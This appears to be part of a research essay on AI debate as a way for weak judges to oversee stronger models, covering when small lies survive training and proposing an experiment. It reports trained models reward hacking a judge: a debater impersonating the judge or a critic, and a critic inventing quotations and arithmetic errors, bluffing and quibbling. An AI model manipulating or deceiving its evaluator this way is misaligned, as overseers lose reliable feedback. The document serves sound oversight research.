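If Bob objects less often, small lies could return before large ones. Suppose he still makes competent objections to a share h of Alice's statements, and ignore any penalty he takes for a failed objection. With the careful judge, a lie of size s lowers Alice's chance of winning by h × 0.9s². If exaggerating raises it by 0.06s, as in the payoff model, lying helps her whenever h is below 0.067/s. Bob would have to stop objecting to more than 93% of her statements before a lie of size 1 helped her, but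 only to more than a third before a lie of size 0.1 did.

The return of lies would also be hard to notice at first. If J is negative and both J and σ stay constant, Rad and colleagues' equation implies that lies take about seven times as long to spread from 1% of statements to 10% as from 10% to 50%. A developer who waited until lies were common would have little time to react. Planting known lies and checking whether Bob still objects would reveal Bob's loss of skill earlier.

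Irving and colleagues saw a similar difficulty with debaters that might try to manipulate the judge. Training is safer if debaters stay honest throughout, and also if debate can correct a sudden large lapse. But a system that is safe only because its debaters have always been honest probably can't cope with such a lapse.

One remedy is to keep copies of the debaters from different stages of training and use them as opponents. Alice then sometimes faces an earlier Bob who still knows how to refute lies, and Bob sometimes faces an earlier Alice who still tells them. Irving and colleagues think this can sometimes prevent bad cycles but isn't always necessary. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo trained against a pool of earlier copies of itself, while later versions didn't use one.

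In the example above, suppose the current Bob has stopped objecting, a third of Alice's debates are against earlier copies of him, and those copies object to 90% of her statements. Then h is 0.3, so lies larger than about 0.22 are unprofitable, but smaller ones are still profitable. Using the earlier copies more often would lower that limit, but lies smaller than 0.067 would be profitable even if Bob objected to every statement.

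Bob may also get the wrong kind of practice from the pool. If training removes the most blatant lies first, early copies of Alice will mostly give him blatant lies to refute. Later copies tell subtler ones, but if the judge rarely upholds objections to those, Bob gains little by learning to find them.

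## What experiments with weak judges found

The account of training so far has relied on equations and on experiments in which researchers mostly added errors to the reward by hand. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which tests debate training with a judge that makes its own mistakes. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. Reward hacking means learning to exploit errors in those verdicts instead of doing the task.

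### Training against a frozen judge

The debates were about competition mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote a critique of it, and the judge decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The debating model could solve slightly fewer at first but soon could solve more. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

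Alice's reward was her share of the judge's eight votes, and Bob received the rest. For comparison, the researchers trained one set of models with a judge that read Alice's solution without any critique, and another model with an answer checker in place of the judge.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
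| Answer checker | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The two-point gain is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the published probability of 99.87% suggests. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is too high because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. It also rests on three runs without Bob and four with him.

The difference after the peak matters more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, but with him her accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy from falling much afterward is much safer to use.

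The researchers also used the Matthews correlation coefficient to track how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. Its square equals the judge's discrimination J (here, how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones) times a similar measure of how far the judge's verdicts can be trusted. The coefficient fell steadily without Bob but stayed stable for much longer with him.

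Without Bob, Alice learned to insert remarks in which she impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice didn't develop these habits when she debated Bob, so debate helped against blatant manipulation.

A further experiment may explain why such habits spread easily. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, performance on new problems fell more with the answer checker than with the judge. They concluded that convincing a judge generalises more easily than solving mathematics, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are the same from one problem to the next. A way of exaggerating that works in a summary about schools may therefore work in one about medicine.

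### Shortcuts and quibbles

Late in debate training, Alice still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Presenting a skipped step as established is similar to using the word "reliably" in her tutoring summary. The judge had to rule on the final answer alone, so a shortcut that led to the right answer broke no rule, and training gave Alice no incentive to avoid it. The dead zone could also explain why these smaller liberties remained after blatant manipulation had gone. The study can't separate the two explanations because its accuracy measure also ignores the reasoning.

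Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. He learned the same behaviour whether his instructions were to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against Alice. He pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles occasionally won him part of the reward but rarely a majority of the votes.

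If conceding wins Bob no votes and a quibble wins him one in eight, he earns 0.125 by quibbling. He therefore has reason to object to everything, as he does before the noisier judge in the payoff model. He will then challenge Alice's small lies, but this restores honesty only if an objection to a real small error wins more votes than an empty quibble. If each wins one vote in eight, Alice gains nothing by correcting the error. The study doesn't report votes by type of objection, so we can't tell from it whether objections to real errors win more.

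In their post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers say they mostly don't care what Bob does as long as Alice's first answer improves, because they discard everything else after training. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that he may lie. This makes sense for their purpose, but it also means the judge receives many false objections, which gives it reason to doubt the justified ones.

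### Limits on the length of critiques

Because Bob tended to win by writing ever longer critiques, the researchers limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized him more the further he went over. They did not limit his private reasoning. Accuracy collapsed when Bob had no word limit, but Alice's peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words, Bob used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

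The researchers worry that the word limits also keep Bob from explaining subtle flaws. This would mostly protect claims that use words such as "reliably", which take longer to refute than a wrong figure. The similar results at 50 and 150 words suggest that Bob could explain the decisive errors in these mathematics problems briefly, but those results are a poor guide to debates about summaries of research.

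### A weaker judge

In another set of runs, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and kept its verdicts under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Bob then bluffed by inventing quotations, falsely accusing Alice of misreading the question and writing in capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. His valid criticisms were almost always about transcription mistakes.

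A judge can confirm a transcription mistake by comparing two lines, even if it can't follow the mathematics. It could just as easily confirm that Alice gave 5 instead of 4 if Bob quoted the trial report and the judge knew the quotation was genuine. Bob invented quotations in these debates, so software that verifies quotations, as in the earlier debates about short stories, might help a weak judge with small lies of this type, though it would help less with the word "reliably".

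When Alice could reply to Bob's critique, training with the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy that the standard judge achieved without a reply. Alice also resorted to capitals and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

The researchers also tested whether training could correct a debater that starts out far from honest. They instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, then learned to ignore the instruction and reached about her usual peak accuracy. This is evidence of a restoring force against blatant lies. But she also recovered when she trained without Bob, so the judge alone must have supplied much of that force. The researchers call the test relatively mild, because a model may give up an instruction more easily than a learned habit.

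When the researchers told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing him. Alice's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against an ordinary Bob.

To see whether the debaters were still learning, the researchers matched each against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training, and there was no clear sign of the cycle in which debaters forget how to refute lies. But this Bob objected to almost everything, so he had little opportunity to forget how to object. The win rates also don't show whether he became worse at finding subtle errors.

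### Knowing that an answer is wrong and proving it

Two more experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* separated Bob's ability to recognise an error from his ability to persuade the judge. The researchers trained him on solutions from an Alice that no longer changed, and this time they used the correct answers to calculate his reward. In one experiment, he earned the reward for correctly classifying her answer as right or wrong, and he learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, he earned it when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading his comments, and he improved only slowly.

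So Bob may know that a statement is false and still fail to get the judge to uphold an honest objection. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too noisy to provide a clear learning signal, or too stubborn to change its first impression. More votes would help only if the judge is noisy. The eight votes could help distinguish the two explanations, since a noisy judge would split its votes on the same critique more often than a stubborn one.

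The task was also harder than Bob's usual one because he had to defend correct solutions as well as refute wrong ones. In ordinary debate, he earns his reward by attacking whatever Alice writes.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with a concurrent experiment that trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an easier set of mathematics problems. The Google DeepMind researchers note that the model had almost mastered these problems before training, and they think this is why the experiment limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or fragments of words. Alice's accuracy rose in that experiment too, but Bob learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and the judge's errors got worse during training. Better answers from Alice therefore don't show that the judge can tell a justified objection from an unjustified one.

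### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

The research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the results. The group could then imitate a better-trained Alice by choosing the solutions that did best with the judge, and a better-trained Bob by choosing the most damaging critiques. It tested 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs.

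Without critiques, choosing the programs that the judge liked best raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding critiques lowered her win rate and raised her accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critiques brought no further significant gain. The researchers don't conclude that training Bob is useless, since the selection may have been too weak and the sample too small to show a benefit. In the Google DeepMind experiments, by contrast, a Bob that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than having no Bob. One possible explanation is that a trained Alice can reuse a successful trick on later questions, which she can't do when her answers are only selected from a ready-made set.

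One programming example shows how little the judge checked. The task was to compute the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. Alice's formula gave the right answer for the sample case but was wrong in general. One critique found no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. According to another, the answer for a network with two arms of length one is 4, whereas the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero after this critique.

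The correct answer is 5. The walker needs one step to reach the first end point, one to return to the centre and an average of three more to reach the other end. The unsuccessful critique had examined the same network, miscalculated the answer as 6 and concluded that the formula worked for it. Both critiques contained an arithmetic error, and the judge's ruling depended on which error Bob made. The judge reached the correct verdict by accepting a false figure, and it could presumably accept a similar figure in an objection to a correct program.

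This judge had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. When Arcadia Alignment let it reason on the programming questions, the main results hardly changed.

The selected critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, apparently because Bob could find a numerical counterexample if he tried often enough. On another question, choosing stronger critiques made accuracy worse. In his strongest critique, Bob named a suspected flaw in the program's search method, but every example he worked through gave the right result. A small lie may put Bob in a similar position, with good reason to doubt a statement but nothing definite to show the judge.

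Bob also wrote these critiques without private reasoning, so he sometimes listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before he reached a real one. The researchers noted that this makes the judge suspicious of the real flaw. According to a further analysis in a follow-up comment on the work, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions where Alice could reply. In all the other settings, reducing random error therefore seems to have helped more than making Bob a stronger opponent.

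### A critic that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Bob could agree or disagree with Alice and was not trained to win. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) extended this work from code and logic to mathematics. It compared debate with consultancy, in which Alice defends her answer without a critic.

They checked their results with Youden's J, another name for the judge's discrimination between right and wrong answers.

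| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain in J over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 28.6 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 26.2 points |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 12.6 points |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 11.6 points |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 4.6 points |
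| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 2.2 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −1.4 points |

*Each gain is twice the published gain in balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right and on wrong answers. The last three differences could easily be chance.*

These gains depend partly on the baseline. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it scored 0.750 when it read Alice's answer without any argument, so debate avoided the harm of a one-sided defence but did not improve on showing the judge the answer alone.

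*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped when Bob was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked his claims. On code, neither condition held for the gpt-oss judge. It showed signs of independent checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate, where it had begun to summarise Bob's opinion instead of testing it. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a stronger one, as large as the debaters, reduced debate's advantage on code from 14.0 points to 3.3 on the paper's main score, because the new judge did much better without Bob.

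Telling a judge to check everything doesn't solve the problem. The original instructions made the 35-billion-parameter judge work through its own examples and treat Alice's defence with suspicion. In some debates, it invented a faulty counterexample and overruled two debaters who had correctly endorsed the answer. Without those instructions, the judge did better after consultancies, and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points.

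Even judges that appeared to check Bob's opinion often agreed with him when he was wrong. On code, the judge in the most successful Qwen pairing had a recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) of 0.875 when Bob was right and 0.466 when he was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" his opinion. Bob is more often wrong on hard questions, which may explain part of the drop.

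Following Bob is a reasonable policy while he has no incentive to mislead. The untrained Bob erred mostly by failing to object to wrong answers, especially on the logic puzzles. The Bob that Google DeepMind trained made the opposite error and objected to nearly everything. A judge that had learned to trust the untrained Bob would be badly misled by the trained one. One commenter argued for similar reasons that the experiment tests a grader with an assistant, not adversarial debate. The results show that a stronger model can give a weaker judge useful information, but not whether training rewards it for doing so.

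### Large and small errors in the same average

All these experiments score a final answer as right or wrong. If the correct answer is 612, then 613 is counted as just as wrong as 5,000, and 612 is counted as right even if the debater exaggerated when arguing for it. None of the experiments varied the size of a false statement, so they measure the judge's ability to tell true from false only as an average over whatever errors the models happened to make.

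Such an average can hide how well a judge detects small lies. Suppose 80% of wrong statements are blatant lies and 20% are lies of size 0.1. The careful judge from the payoff model, whose detection rate is 0.05 + 0.9s², has an average J of 72.2 points. A judge whose detection rate rises steeply from the start, at 0.05 + 0.9s, has an average J of 73.8 points. The averages are almost the same, although the second judge's J for the small lies is ten times as high.

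### An experiment that varies the size of a lie

A three-part experiment could use published research reports, because their figures are known and a researcher can alter them by any amount. The judge should see only the passages the debaters quote, so that it has to rely on the debate.

1. *Measure the judge.* The researcher writes each statement in several versions: an accurate one, and others that overstate the figure by 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%. Bob objects to every version, including the accurate one, at the same length. The share of objections that the judge upholds at each size gives the detection curve, and the share for accurate statements gives the false-alarm rate.
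2. *Measure the opponent.* Bob receives the same statements after debate training, but can now stay silent. The researcher records how often he objects at each size.
3. *Train from several starting points.* The researcher first teaches separate copies of Alice to overstate figures by 0%, 5%, 25% or 50% on average. Each copy then goes through debate training, and the researcher measures its average overstatement on new reports as training proceeds.

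The first part requires no training but can require many judgments. The table shows how many objections the researcher would need at each size for the careful judge's J to equal two standard errors.

| Lie size | J | Objections to lies, and as many to true statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.5 points | 20 |
| 0.31 | 8.6 points | 90 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 points | 5,100 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 points | 77,000 |

Testing whether the curve starts flat takes much less data. At a lie size of 0.1, J would be 9 points on the steep curve and 0.9 on the careful judge's curve. About a hundred objections of each kind would separate these predictions by two standard errors. The objections should concern different statements, because repeated votes on one statement would mostly show how the judge treats that statement.

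In the third part, the direction in which each copy of Alice moves matters as much as its final level. If every copy returns to accurate figures, honesty has a wide basin of attraction. If the copy that starts at 50% improves but the copy that starts at 5% stays there, the bottom of the basin is flat. If the 50% copy improves, the copy that starts at 0% begins to exaggerate, and both settle at the same level, training is pulling Alice towards a small lie, as the payoff model predicts for the careful judge.

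The measure of overstatement should record whether each error is above or below the true figure, because honest mistakes fall on both sides and largely cancel, whereas exaggerations add up. The researcher should also include verbal claims such as "reliably", with experts rating how far each wording goes beyond the evidence, since training might correct the figures but not the wording.

Two comparison runs would help explain a failure. In one, Bob has to object to every statement. If small lies disappear in that run but survive in ordinary debate, they survive because Bob doesn't object to them. If they survive in both, the judge probably can't tell them from the truth, or rewards them for some other reason. In the other run, Alice trains with the judge alone, which would show how much of any correction comes from Bob.

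The researcher would have to repeat the first part after training, using statements and objections written by the trained debaters. The debaters may have found wordings that make a lie harder for the judge to recognise than an overstatement of the same size was before training.
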